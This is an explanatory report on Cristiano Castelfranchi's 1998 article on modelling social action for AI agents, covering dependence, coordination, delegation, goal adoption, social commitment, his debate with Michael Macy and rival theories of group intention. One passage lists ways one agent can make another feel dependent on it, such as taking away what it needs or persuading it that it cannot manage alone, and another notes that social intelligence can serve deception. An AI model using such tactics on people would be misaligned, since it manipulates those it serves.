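# Cristiano Castelfranchi's "Modelling Social Action for AI Agents" (1998)

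## What is the paper, and what problem was it meant to solve?

"Modelling Social Action for AI Agents" is an article by the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, published in 1998 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It is about what an agent, whether a person or a program, must believe and want to compete with others, help them, rely on them or work in an organisation with them. Castelfranchi starts from the individual. He argues that groups and organisations rest on each member's beliefs and goals about the others, and also on social structures that members may all be unaware of.

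Castelfranchi was a researcher at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council when the paper appeared in 1998. He had coordinated one unit there on AI and cognitive models and another on social psychology. According to a biographical note in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (JASSS), he is among the pioneers of distributed AI in Italy and Europe.

The paper began as an invited lecture at IJCAI-97, the 1997 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The lecture's topic, according to the JASSS note, was social reasoning for AI agents. A ten-page version appeared in the proceedings (pages 1567–1576) as Castelfranchi (1997), *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*. The longer journal version, which spells the first word "Modelling", is on pages 157–182 of volume 103. The volume is dated 1998, but the article went online in January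 1999, and the MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research data, lists it under 12 January 1999.

This account is based on the article's abstract, Castelfranchi's other writings and other authors' work on closely related subjects. The article is conceptual. In the abstract, Castelfranchi defines terms, draws distinctions and criticises rival views, and he mentions no experiment, simulation or working program.

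### Agents in the 1990s

Researchers in the 1990s had no agreed definition of an agent. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged this in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* and defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. A situated system senses its surroundings and can change them, and an autonomous one acts without direct human intervention. A thermostat is situated and autonomous, but it is not flexible. Jennings and colleagues required a flexible system to respond to changes in good time, take the initiative, and interact with other agents and with people when that helps it or them. Their definition therefore made social ability part of being an agent, but left open what that ability consists of.

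A multi-agent system puts several such programs into one world. *Multiagent Systems* (Sycara, 1998) lists four characteristics: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, nothing controls the system as a whole, the data are decentralized, and the agents compute asynchronously. People built such systems because some problems were too big for one program, or because the information was held in different places, as when several people with separate calendars want to schedule a meeting. The parent field, distributed AI, had held its first workshop at MIT in 1980. By the late 1990s, agent programs were used for tasks ranging from e-mail filtering to air-traffic control.

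Researchers disagreed over how much modelling and planning an agent should do. Older planning systems, such as STRIPS, held a symbolic model of the world and a list of possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. The search grows exponentially with the complexity of the task, so the system may find the best plan too late to use it. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, the best-known critic of this approach, proposed doing without the model. His agents consisted of layered behaviours, each a simple link from perception to action, and some behaviours could suppress the output of others.

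Reactive agents of this kind do not model their environment or take account of the past or the future. A group of them can still do complicated things together, as in MANTA, a simulation of ants, and can finish a task after losing a member. But Sycara also notes that a reactive agent cannot foresee how its choices affect the whole group, and that the designer has to find the right behaviours by trial and error.

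Cognitive agents, which Sycara calls deliberative, act on an inner representation of the world and of what they want. Their best-known design is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of the role intentions play when people reason about what to do. A BDI agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, works out its options, selects some as intentions, and acts.

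Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explained the three components using air-traffic management, where their system OASIS was on trial at Sydney airport. The system's beliefs are its stored information about wind, runways and aircraft. They can be wrong, since only some aircraft report the wind, and only at some places. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing flight QF001 at 19:00, landing QF003 at 19:01, and getting as much traffic as possible through the runway. These may clash. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently settled on. If the system recalculated everything each time the wind shifted, it would spend its time calculating, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry on with a plan that no longer fits. So it keeps its intention until something important enough changes.

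Rao and Georgeff also recorded two objections to the design. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes, while people in sociology and distributed AI doubted that three are enough. Rao and Georgeff responded to the second objection by claiming only that the three are necessary. Castelfranchi's work bears on this objection. In the air-traffic example, the objectives are given as part of the task, and the three attitudes don't explain how an agent comes to have a goal because another agent has it. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) uses "goal" much more broadly than BDI uses "desire". His goals include bodily needs, intentions, goals that reach the agent from outside through requests, promises and norms, and desires, which he limits to pleasant goals that arise from within.

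### The assumption of a shared task

When several agents share a world, their designers need a way to divide the work among them. The standard method was the Contract Net protocol, which Smith and Davis developed around 1980. An agent with a task that it cannot do alone, or can split into parts, announces the task to the network. Other agents reply with bids stating how well they could do it, and the announcer awards the task to the best bidder. Busy agents need not bid, which balances the load automatically.

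Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a short survey of distributed AI, spelled out the assumptions behind this approach. Any agent that can do a task and has no other commitment willingly accepts it. Agents share partial results without expecting anything in return. Both assume that the whole system has one problem to solve and that every agent is unselfishly committed to solving it. Jennings and colleagues confirm that most early work in the field dealt with groups of agents pursuing common goals.

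Critics called the assumption of a common goal contrived. Durfee also reports the reply that the agents are artificial, so a designer can simply give them a common goal. That seems a fair answer for a system that one team builds from end to end. Even then, agents with a common goal can disagree about how to achieve it. Specialists in marketing, design and manufacture may all want to make a good, profitable car, but each interprets that goal using different knowledge and preferences.

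The reply fails when different people or firms build the agents. Jennings and colleagues compare agents with objects, the ordinary building blocks of many programs, in the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." An object runs a procedure whenever another object calls for it, which does no harm because one designer made them all. An agent instead receives a request, which it may refuse if the action is not in its interest.

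An agent can have selfish reasons to act for another, such as payment. By 1992 a number of researchers were already treating agents as purely selfish utility maximisers and asking when cooperation would benefit them, for example because they expect to meet again and fear punishment. Castelfranchi was far from alone in giving up the assumption that agents are built to be benevolent, though he also objected to the game-theoretic alternative.

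Castelfranchi and his Rome colleagues wanted to explain why agents would interact before anyone had given them a joint task. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) held that interaction among autonomous agents still lacked a theoretical foundation, and that the missing theory had to explain why agents have social goals at all. They proposed to build it on interdependence. In *Distributed artificial intelligence from a socio-cognitive standpoint*, Miceli, Cesta and Rizzo (1995) also traced the reasons for interaction to power, dependence and help. If one agent needs something that only another can bring about, it has a reason to concern itself with that other agent, even without a joint task.

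Starting from the shared task also hides the differences between the many kinds of cooperation, because a designer who begins by dividing up a common task never has to distinguish them. Castelfranchi listed some of these kinds in his 2011 lecture. Agents may find that they already had a goal in common, or one may adopt the other's goal. They may have a joint plan in mind and know each other's part in it. They may serve a plan that only a third party has in mind, without understanding its purpose, or they may be parts of a self-organising pattern. In *Modeling the Social Intelligence We Need*, Castelfranchi (2013) still listed the reasons for cooperating and the nature of cooperation among the questions for the field.

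### The four claims

The abstract of *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* ends with four main claims, lettered (a) to (d). In plain words they are these:

- (a) All social life, competition as much as cooperation, has its foundation in the social action and the mind of the individual. To get from what single agents do to what a group does, a theory has to pass through individual actions that are themselves social.
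- (b) Important levels of coordination and cooperation require cognitive agents, that is, agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.
- (c) Thinking, communicating and agreeing are still not enough to model cooperation or to build it. Researchers must also formalise structures and constraints that exist before anyone has thought about them, and even agents that plan and deliberate need forms of cooperation that emerge without a plan.
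- (d) AI and cognitive science are heading for a synthesis that reconciles action tied to the immediate situation with planning, reactivity with mental representation, and cognition with emergence and self-organisation.

Under claim (a), a theorist may not start with the group as a ready-made actor, or with individuals who have only private concerns and then add them up. Claim (b) applies only to "important levels", so it leaves room for coordination among agents with little or no mind. It does contradict the view that simple reactions suffice for everything, and (c) contradicts the view that a BDI agent with a good communication protocol would suffice.

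Unlike the other claims, claim (d) is a forecast about a discipline, and part of it had already come true. Jennings and colleagues describe how researchers found purely reactive and purely deliberative designs inadequate for most problems and turned to hybrid agents made of layers. Typically, the bottom layer reacts to raw sensor input, and the top layer represents other agents, including their goals and beliefs. This reconciles the two approaches within a single agent. Castelfranchi also wants emergence to operate among deliberating agents, so that their society has unplanned order.

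### The two confusions

In the abstract, Castelfranchi also complains of "current confusions" between social and collective action and between communication and social action, but he doesn't explain them there. Rosaria Conte's *Artificial social intelligence* (1999) discusses very similar mistakes at more length. Conte worked at the same institute in Rome as Castelfranchi and had written the book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995) with him.

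A collective action takes several agents acting together, whereas a social action needs only one agent that acts on what it believes or wants about another's mind. A driver who brakes because a pedestrian seems about to step into the road acts socially, even though the two do not form a group. Anyone who confuses the two notions will look for sociality only in groups and attribute it to the system as a whole. Conte asks why researchers should think of individual agents as generally intelligent but socially deficient. In her view, individuals must have social intelligence before social and collective phenomena can occur.

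Castelfranchi also describes the opposite case, in which a designer can build a convention into every agent as a fixed constraint on its behavior. The outcome is collective because all the agents behave alike, but none of them needs social intelligence to produce it. The agents lose some autonomy, because they cannot consider the convention and decide whether to break it.

The confusion about communication clearly came from how the field worked. As Durfee notes, most research gave agents explicit protocols and unambiguous message formats, so in practice they interacted by exchanging messages. But agents can also affect one another without sending messages. In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi said that a common world means interference, and not necessarily communication. Interference is his term for the effect, good or bad, of one agent's action on another agent's goals. Two agents that draw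 on the same limited supply interfere with each other even if they never communicate, and if one guesses what the other is after and gets it first, it has also acted socially without communicating.

Conte adds that agents can use social intelligence to deceive, manipulate and exploit as well as to communicate, and she treats it as a more general capacity on which communication depends. She describes another misunderstanding, which Castelfranchi's abstract doesn't mention but which stems from the assumption that agents are helpful. Some people think social intelligence is a virtue, a disposition to be good to others. Conte defines it as a capacity to achieve one's own goals, so an agent that doesn't care about others can still have a lot of it.

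## How does the paper build social action out of individual agents?

The abstract of *Modelling Social Action for AI Agents* starts with agents that merely get in each other's way and works up to agents that make contracts. The definitions of these steps in this report come from other texts that Castelfranchi and his colleagues wrote between 1992 and 2022, so the article may word them differently.

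In an invented example, agent A can program but not translate, and it needs an Italian version of its software manual. Agent B can translate but not program, and it needs a program that checks its terminology. They could be two people or two pieces of software.

### Interference and dependence

Suppose A and B use the same server. A's work slows down when B runs a long job and gets easier when B leaves a technical glossary in a shared folder. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, call these negative and positive interference, the two ways agents in a common world can affect each other's goals. B's long job would not interfere with A if A had nothing to run.

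In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) says that A depends on B for an action α and a goal q when A has the goal q but is not able, or not in a position, to achieve it, and B has the power to achieve it by doing α. Here q is the existence of an Italian manual, and α is translating the manual. Saying only that A depends on B is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the action and the goal. If A decides not to sell its software in Italy, the dependence ends, although neither agent's abilities have changed.

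The definition makes "power" look more clear-cut than it is. Falcone and Castelfranchi give each agent a degree of ability between 0 and 1, which is its probability of succeeding at the task. An agent has the power if its degree of ability is above a high threshold, and lacks it below a lower one. Between the two, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. They also count A as dependent on B when A's own means are merely less convenient than B's. This makes sense if A has the further goal of saving time or effort, since it may well need B's help for that, even though it doesn't strictly need B for the task.

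B also depends on A, because it needs a program and A can write one. Castelfranchi calls this reciprocal dependence, in which each agent needs the other but for a different goal. It leads to exchange, in this case a program for a translation. A cares about B getting the program only because that gets A's manual translated, so A may be tempted to cheat.

Now suppose a city invites bids for software with Italian documentation. Both agents want to win, but neither can put together a bid alone, so if A lets B down, A loses the bid as well. This is mutual dependence, in which the agents need each other for one and the same goal. It leads to cooperation in Castelfranchi's strict sense.

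The same pair can be in both situations at once, with respect to different goals. Both want the bid to succeed, but each presumably also wants a large share of the fee, so their goals conflict when they divide the money.

For Castelfranchi, dependence passes from A through B to C only when B needs C to perform the action that A needs from B. Suppose A needs B to translate a manual into Italian. A also depends on C if B cannot translate it without a dictionary that only C owns, but not if B needs C only to mend its roof. A diagram with an arrow for each dependence would therefore be misleading unless each arrow also showed the action and the goal.

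How much A's need weakens its position depends on who else is available. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it OR-dependence when any one of several agents would do, and AND-dependence when A needs all of them. They also estimate A's potential for negotiation by counting the agents that can help A and need A's help in return. Each agent's weight in the count is divided by one plus the number of competitors asking for its help. If two other programmers also want B to translate for them and can offer it something, B adds only a third as much to the estimate as it would if A were the only one asking.

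So far both agents have known the facts, but suppose A does not know that B can translate. A still depends on B objectively, whatever anyone believes, but has no reason to ask B for help. It may give up or turn to a worse translator. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent can overlook its dependence because it thinks it has a power that it lacks, because it fails to see that the other agent has that power, or for both reasons. A makes only the second mistake. The opposite errors produce imaginary dependence, as when A relies on someone who turns out not to know Italian, or pays for a job it could have done itself.

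A therefore approaches an agent it believes it depends on, but this can work only if the dependence is objective. Objective dependence is itself partly a matter of belief, because Falcone and Castelfranchi also hold that a cognitive agent does not really have a power unless it knows that it has it. A can depend on B for a translation without knowing it, but only if B knows that it can translate.

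### Coordination

An agent that notices interference can adjust to it by coordinating. The 1998 article defines coordination as the part of an agent's activity that deals with interference from a changing environment, whether that interference brings opportunities or obstacles. Coordination need not be social, since an agent can also coordinate with a moving object. *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (2004), which Castelfranchi wrote with Omicini, Ricci and others, adopts this definition.

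One of Castelfranchi's three distinctions is between reactive and anticipatory coordination. Agent A coordinates reactively if it pauses its work when the server slows down, and anticipatorily if it expects agent B's evening job and does its own work in the morning. *Social Goals in Conversational Cooperation* (Boella, Damiano and Lesmo, 2000) applies anticipatory coordination to conversation. A shop assistant who is asked for cigarettes answers "No. We ran out" because they foresee that a bare "no" might sound like a refusal to help and could offend the customer.

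Coordination can also be unilateral, where only A watches B and works around it, or bilateral, where each does this with the other. Omicini and colleagues add further forms according to what the agents know about being watched. In the fullest form, which they call mutual (unrelated to mutual dependence), each agent also knows that the other intends to coordinate. In their example, one agent is picking up litter, and another that wants the road clean sees this and starts on the other side, so they divide the work without negotiating. If the first agent knows that the other is watching, it can also use its ordinary work to tell the other that it is cleaning there.

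Finally, coordination can be selfish or collaborative. A is being selfish if it moves its job to the morning to finish sooner, and collaborating if it does so to leave the server free for B. The observable behavior may be identical, so an outsider needs to know A's goals to tell which it is.

### Weak and strong social action

A can avoid B's jobs just by looking at a chart of the server's load, as it would plan around a power cut. This is coordination, but not yet social action. A performs a weak social action when it acts on a belief about B's mind, for example that B intends to finish its glossary tonight. At this stage A wants nothing from B and only plans around B's intention.

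In strong social action, A also has a goal about what B does, believes or wants. For example, A may want B to translate the manual, to stay out of a competition, or to believe that the deadline has passed. So "strong" doesn't mean friendlier or more cooperative.

*Cambiare la mente* ("Changing the Mind"), an article from Castelfranchi's institute, argues that people read minds mainly because they need to change them, and that researchers on mind reading have underestimated this. On that view, weak social action is often just preparation for strong social action.

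Agent A influences agent B when it changes B's mind in order to change what B does. In Castelfranchi's 2011 model, beliefs support goals, goals lead to an intention, and the intention leads to action, so A can intervene at several points. It can give B a new reason to act, such as the belief that A will write a program in return, or arouse a goal that conflicts with what B is now doing.

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe some unpleasant ways for one agent, A, to make another, B, feel more dependent on it. A could take away something B needs to be independent, or persuade B that it can no longer manage alone. A could also awaken a new desire in B that B cannot satisfy without A, or make rival programmers look less capable.

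Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, connect influence with dependence. If A depends on B, one can predict that A will want to influence B and that B has the power to influence A. For example, B can ask A for a program because A needs a translation. But objective dependence alone is not enough to predict what A will want, because A has no such reason to influence B until it knows that B can translate.

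### Delegation and the autonomy it leaves

In *Healing social sciences' psycho-phobia* (2015), Castelfranchi calls goal delegation and goal adoption the atoms of exchange, cooperation, group action and organisation. The delegating agent relies on another. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi describe delegation as including another agent's action in one's own plan.

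The simplest kind, weak delegation, requires no contact between the agents. Suppose B happens to be translating A's manual for its own use, and A finds out and decides to wait. Falcone and Castelfranchi list what has to be true of A:

- A has the goal that the manual be translated.
- A believes that B has the power to translate it.
- A believes that B will do so in time and, if B is a cognitive agent, that B intends to.
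- A prefers to get the translation through B.
- A has the goal of getting it through B.
- A consequently has the goal of not doing the job itself.

The first four conditions make up A's trust in B, and the last two make up A's decision to rely on B. All six concern A's mind, so B may know nothing about the arrangement. Even so, if B has a mind, A's goal about B's action is enough to make the delegation strong social action. A can also delegate weakly to something without a mind.

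If B wasn't already going to translate the manual, A has to influence B, usually by asking. What A asks for determines how much B gets to decide.

| What A asks for | What A specifies | What B decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Replace these terms with the ones on this list" | Every step | Nothing beyond carrying out the steps |
| "Translate the manual" | The result | How to reach the result |
| "Update the translation whenever necessary" | The task | Whether and when to act |

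The top row is what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, which leaves B only executive autonomy. The other two rows are kinds of open delegation. B has planning autonomy when it can choose how to reach the result. Goal autonomy, being allowed to have goals of one's own, goes beyond executive and planning autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave it out when they grade delegation, though in 2011 Castelfranchi called it the true form of autonomy.

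A may delegate openly out of laziness or lack of skill, but often A cannot specify the task completely, because carrying it out takes local and up-to-date knowledge. For example, B may discover halfway through that Italian users know a function by a different name. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. The drawback is that a more intelligent helper is more likely to do something A did not expect.

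A separately chooses how to control the work. It can check the translation itself, have a third agent check it, leave the checking to B, or let nobody do it. The more control A gives up, the more autonomy B has. Because A does not know Italian, it can hardly check the work itself, so it depends on others for the checking as well as the translation. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, A's trust in each of B's abilities determines how much it hands over. It may trust B to choose the right words but not to decide which chapters matter.

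### Adoption

Adoption is the other side, that of the agent that helps. An autonomous agent acts on its own goals, so how can it come to act on someone else's? Castelfranchi's answer in the 2011 lecture is that the other agent's goal becomes one of its own, on a condition. He writes it as a formula:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (BEL x (Goal y p)))

The left side reads "x adopts from y the goal that p". On the right, (Goal y p) means that y has the goal p, and BEL x means that x believes this. R-Goal stands for a relativized goal, which x holds relative to a belief. The formula means that x has the goal p because x believes that y has it, and only as long as x believes so.

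Let x be B, y be A, and p the existence of an Italian manual. If A cancels the Italian edition and tells B, B drops the goal. If A cancels it without telling B, B goes on translating, because the condition is B's belief that A wants the manual, and that belief hasn't changed. If B would still want an Italian manual after hearing that A no longer did, B has not adopted A's goal in this sense, but has the same goal independently.

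The condition works in only one direction, since B can stop translating even though it knows that A still wants the manual, for example because A has failed to deliver the program. The formula doesn't include B's motive, so Castelfranchi adds a chain of goals. The chain starts with B's own motive, such as getting its program. To satisfy that motive, B wants A to get what A wants. B therefore wants the manual to exist in Italian, and so intends to translate it.

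In Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, a reply to the sociologist Michael Macy, he distinguishes three motives:

- Terminal adoption is not a means to any further advantage that the agent has in mind. B translates the manual out of friendship.
- Instrumental adoption serves the adopter's private goals. A farmer satisfies the chickens' need for food in order to eat them later. Exchange also belongs here, as when B translates in order to get its program.
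- Cooperative adoption serves a goal that both agents have. B translates A's text because the joint bid needs it.

Castelfranchi concedes in the lecture that cooperative adoption could count as a special case of instrumental adoption, since B also gains from it. He separates the two because they lead to different behavior. A partner may do better by cheating in an exchange but would harm itself by cheating in a joint bid.

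An old objection to terminal adoption is that friends help each other for the pleasure of helping, so all adoption is really selfish. This can be answered with Castelfranchi's distinction between expected results that motivate an action and those the agent merely expects. B may know that it will enjoy helping A, but the help is selfish only if B helps for the sake of the enjoyment. This answers the claim that unselfish help is impossible, but it doesn't show how common such help is, and Castelfranchi calls it rare.

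Castelfranchi also denies that unselfish help is irrational. He sees rational choice as a method for choosing the best action given one's goals, and it does not prescribe what those goals should be. An agent can therefore plan a friend's rescue as rationally as its own career.

Besides differing in motive, adopters differ in how far they look beyond the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) distinguish five levels, which the manual can illustrate:

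- Literal help: B translates exactly what A sent.
- Overhelp: B also translates the error messages, which A will need next.
- Critical help: B delivers the Italian text, but by revising an existing translation instead of making a new one.
- Critical overhelp: B revises the existing translation and also does the error messages.
- Hypercritical help: B sees that the manual describes an outdated version, and works on a new manual that A had not thought of.

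At the deeper levels, B has to understand what A wants the translation for, which separates a collaborator from a tool. Help at these levels can also cause conflict, even though B means well. B might rename the menu items in the manual while A's program keeps the old names. A might know that the existing translation is bad. Or B might have no authority to change the task, which Falcone and Castelfranchi consider a particular problem in organisations.

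### Social commitment

Delegation and adoption can occur together without amounting to an agreement. Suppose A is counting on B to translate a manual, and B has privately decided to do it as a favor. A is delegating and B is adopting A's goal, but neither knows the other's attitude, and B would break no promise by changing its mind.

Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation strict when B knows that A is relying on B and accepts the task, and they call adoption strict when A knows about B's help and accepts it. Each requires the other, and together they form a contract. Both agents now believe, and believe that the other believes, that A wants the translation, expects it in time and will not do it itself, and that B can produce it and intends to do so for A. They also both believe that B is socially committed to A to do it.

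A social commitment is a bond between two agents. B can give up a private intention whenever it likes, but once B has committed to A to do a translation, B owes A the translation and A is entitled to it. The commitment also binds A, because if B is entitled to do the job, it is common knowledge between them that A will not oppose it or act surprised when B goes ahead. A and B need not form a group with its own joint commitment, since B can be committed to A when A has promised only to let B do the work.

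Because the bond is between two agents, B completely fulfils it only when B has done what it promised and A knows this, as Omicini and colleagues point out. If B finishes the translation and leaves it in a folder that A never opens, A has an Italian manual but doesn't know it, so B still has to tell A.

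## Why does cooperation need minds, and why are minds not enough?

Suppose the log of a shared server shows that B put an Italian translation of A's manual in A's folder. B may have done this as a favor or to get a program in return, or it may have translated the manual for its own use and saved it in the wrong place. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, but B adopted A's goal only in the first two.

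### What behavior leaves out

Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, holds that whether an act is altruistic depends only on the agent's state of mind. The translation was altruistic only if B adopted A's goal as a terminal goal, that is, for A's own good. It is not enough that B lost something by translating and A benefited, or even that B meant the translation to help A.

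An observer who watches for longer may be able to infer B's motives from its behavior. When A stops supplying programs, B will stop translating if it was trading, but probably not if it was being kind. A sceptic may therefore treat "motive" as shorthand for such patterns, which seems partly right. But to predict what B will do in a new situation, the sceptic has to guess what B is trying to achieve, and so relies on goals too. The sceptic can still dispute whether B must represent its goals explicitly.

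Castelfranchi thinks it matters whether a system represents its goal, because a system can behave as if it had a goal it doesn't have. His example is a heating system whose designers wanted it to burn as little fuel as possible. An observer might conclude that saving fuel is the system's goal, but the system represents only the temperature setting and acts only to reach it. Castelfranchi calls saving fuel a pseudo-goal. If fuel ran short, the system would presumably go on heating the room to the same temperature.

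Insects cooperate without anything like human intentions, which makes them a harder case for Castelfranchi. He admits that science has no single definition of communication or cooperation that covers both insects and people. Researchers define these things by adaptive function in insects and by intention in people. His argument shows that one cannot tell a favor from a trade without referring to goals, but not that all cooperation requires minds. A needs to know whether B did a favor or made a trade before relying on B again.

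### The exchange with Macy

On 3 January 1998 JASSS published a short debate between Castelfranchi and the sociologist Michael Macy. In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, Macy (1998) asked how social order can arise among agents that act independently but need one another. He described the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets payoff T and the cooperator gets S. Mutual cooperation gives each player R, and mutual defection gives each P. Since T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

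Game theorists usually explain cooperation by having the players meet repeatedly, so that each has future cooperation to lose. Macy thought this explained too little of everyday life. People take turns, stand in line and reply promptly without calculating what they might lose. In his view, they follow rules that have survived because of their past consequences, either reinforced by a person's own experience or spread from one person to another.

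Castelfranchi agreed that consequences feed back on behavior, but he accused Macy of equating rationality with selfishness. He argued that an altruistic agent may be less competitive than a selfish one without being less rational.

In *Reply*, Macy (1998) readily agreed that rationality need not imply egoism. His own paper had argued for treating egoism as something that varies. He had also considered the idea that altruists are rational agents whose preferences include other people's welfare. He disliked it because he thought it makes all behavior rational by definition and shifts the question to where preferences come from, which game theory doesn't address. Macy and Castelfranchi were therefore closer on selfishness than Castelfranchi's response suggests.

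Castelfranchi also objected that game theorists define cooperation as a move that carries a penalty for the cooperator, so that agents face each other as opponents. He asked why a cooperative move should by definition be less convenient than the alternatives. His counterexample was the kind of case that the joint bid illustrates, where both agents' actions are necessary and neither gains by cheating.

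### The argument in numbers

Castelfranchi gave no figures, but we can test the claim with invented ones. In an exchange, suppose each service adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts 2 from the provider's. With a common goal, suppose success adds 5 to every member's payoff and each contribution subtracts 2 from the contributor's. The table gives B's payoff.

| Situation | B does its part | B does not |
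|---|---|---|
| Exchange, A serves B | 3 | 5 |
| Exchange, A does not serve B | −2 | 0 |
| Common goal that needs both, A contributes | 3 | 0 |
| Common goal that needs both, A does not contribute | −2 | 0 |
| Any two of three suffice, both others contribute | 3 | 5 |
| Any two of three suffice, one other contributes | 3 | 0 |
| Any two of three suffice, no other contributes | −2 | 0 |

The exchange is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −2. If A has already written the program, B gets 3 by translating the manual and 5 by keeping the program and doing nothing.

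If a joint bid needs both agents and A contributes, B gets 3 by contributing and 0 by defecting. B still spends 2 on the work, but no other move would leave B better off. In this sense, Castelfranchi is right that cooperation need not carry a penalty.

Two agents that want exactly the same thing may still both do nothing because neither trusts the other enough. If B contributes, it gains 3 when A also contributes and loses 2 when A does not. If p is the probability that A will contribute, B can expect 5p − 2 from contributing and 0 from defecting, so it should contribute only if p is above 0.4.

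The temptation to cheat also returns when the group has a spare member. If any two of three agents can win the bid and the other two are already working on it, B gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping. So a common goal removes the temptation only if each agent is also indispensable. Castelfranchi included this condition in his response to Macy, but it greatly narrows the argument, because many large groups can do without any one member.

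Game theory can handle everything in the table. The joint bid that needs both agents is a standard game, known as the assurance game or stag hunt. Payoffs can also represent any motive. For example, suppose B values each unit of A's payoff at w units of its own. In the exchange, A gets 3 if B reciprocates and −2 if B cheats. Reciprocating is then worth 3 + 3w to B and cheating is worth 5 − 2w, so B will reciprocate if w is above 0.4.

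In a panel discussion with the game theorist Ken Binmore, Castelfranchi accepted that payoffs can do this (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998, *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*). He objected to how economists use the theory, not to its mathematics, because they call the point obvious and then assume the profit motive anyway.

Some disagreements remain despite this concession. Game theory takes w as given, whereas Castelfranchi wants to know why B cares about A's result and whether B would still care if A had nothing to offer. He also denies that people have the goal of maximising utility. An economist's agent looks for the use of its resources that will earn the most. Castelfranchi's agent starts from something it wants, such as an Italian manual, and looks for ways to get it. If B raises its price, the first agent may move its money to an unrelated project that pays better, while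 the second will probably look for another translator.

Binmore and Castelfranchi also differed over what to rely on in practice. Binmore said that a workable society can't depend on people being saints, so only arrangements that suit their incentives will last. Castelfranchi replied that you can make agents serve a group either by changing their incentives, for example with a tax on pollution, or by giving them motives such as sympathy or loyalty. Human societies use both, and he wanted researchers to find out by experiment where each works better.

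Finally, payoffs alone don't determine what happens in the joint bid, because it has two stable outcomes, one in which both agents contribute and one in which neither does. Colman (2003) argues in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* that rational choice theory runs into intractable problems with interactive decisions like this one. Binmore answers that a society has learned from its history which stable outcome to follow. Castelfranchi looks instead at what the members want from one another.

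### What holds a group together

In the abstract of *Modelling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi criticises the "shared mind" view of groups and says that the members' social goals are what really hold joint activity together. On the shared-mind view, A and B are a team because they have the same plan for the bid and each believes the other will carry out its part. Castelfranchi adds that each must want the other to do so.

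Suppose B falls behind with the translation. If A only expected B to finish, it will revise its forecast and perhaps withdraw from the bid. If A also wants B to finish, it has a reason to remind B, lend it a dictionary or find someone to take over a chapter. Agents can even have matching beliefs without cooperating. In the exchange above, both may plan to cheat, and each may correctly expect the other to do so.

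This is a good argument against the view that matching beliefs and plans are enough for cooperation, but the best-known theories of group action all include something more.

The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus (1996) had met Castelfranchi's demand two years before his paper, in the same journal. They set out what the members of a group need in order to have a collaborative plan. The members must mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for the action, and there must be individual or group plans for its parts. Each member must also intend that the group do the action and that the others succeed in their parts. If Kate and Dan cook dinner together, and Dan makes the main course, Kate must intend that he succeed in making it. Like Castelfranchi, Grosz and Kraus build group action from the attitudes of individuals. They note that a mental state belonging to the group itself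 would seem to require that someone design all the agents together.

Castelfranchi would object to the word "intend" because, as he argues in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, nobody can strictly intend another autonomous agent's action. Someone who says "I have the intention that John goes to Naples" means they intend to bring it about that John goes. But Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something be the case, and only the first directly commits an agent to planning and acting. Their "intending that" is close to what Castelfranchi calls a goal, so this part of the dispute is largely about words.

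The philosopher John Searle instead places the shared element in each member's own intention. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, quote his view that this intention has the form "we intend", is biologically primitive, and can't be reduced to ordinary intentions. Searle doesn't believe in a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), he thinks even a brain in a vat could have such an intention.

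A defender of Searle can object that wanting the others to do their parts is not enough, since A might want B's translation and trick B into producing it. The encyclopedia reports a similar point from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's work: someone who intends to influence others so that they do what is necessary has only extended their own plans to include other people's actions. Castelfranchi can answer that his account of contracts requires B to knowingly adopt A's goal and commit itself to A, and that a deceived B has done neither. Searle would presumably still find the "we" missing. Castelfranchi's claim (a) commits him to explaining the "we" through individual social action, whereas Searle takes it as a starting point.

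Raimo Tuomela, another philosopher, comes closer to Castelfranchi on obligation. In his account, members who have a full joint intention have agreed to act jointly, and the agreement obliges them to adopt the intentions it requires. Grosz and Hunsberger mention Castelfranchi's social commitments alongside this account because those commitments involve similar obligations and rights. But Tuomela also distinguishes intending as a member of a group (the "we-mode") from intending as a private person (the "I-mode"). He holds that the we-mode cannot be reduced to the I-mode and that the two can conflict. Castelfranchi instead builds his theory from individual attitudes, which one agent can have even if the other does not.

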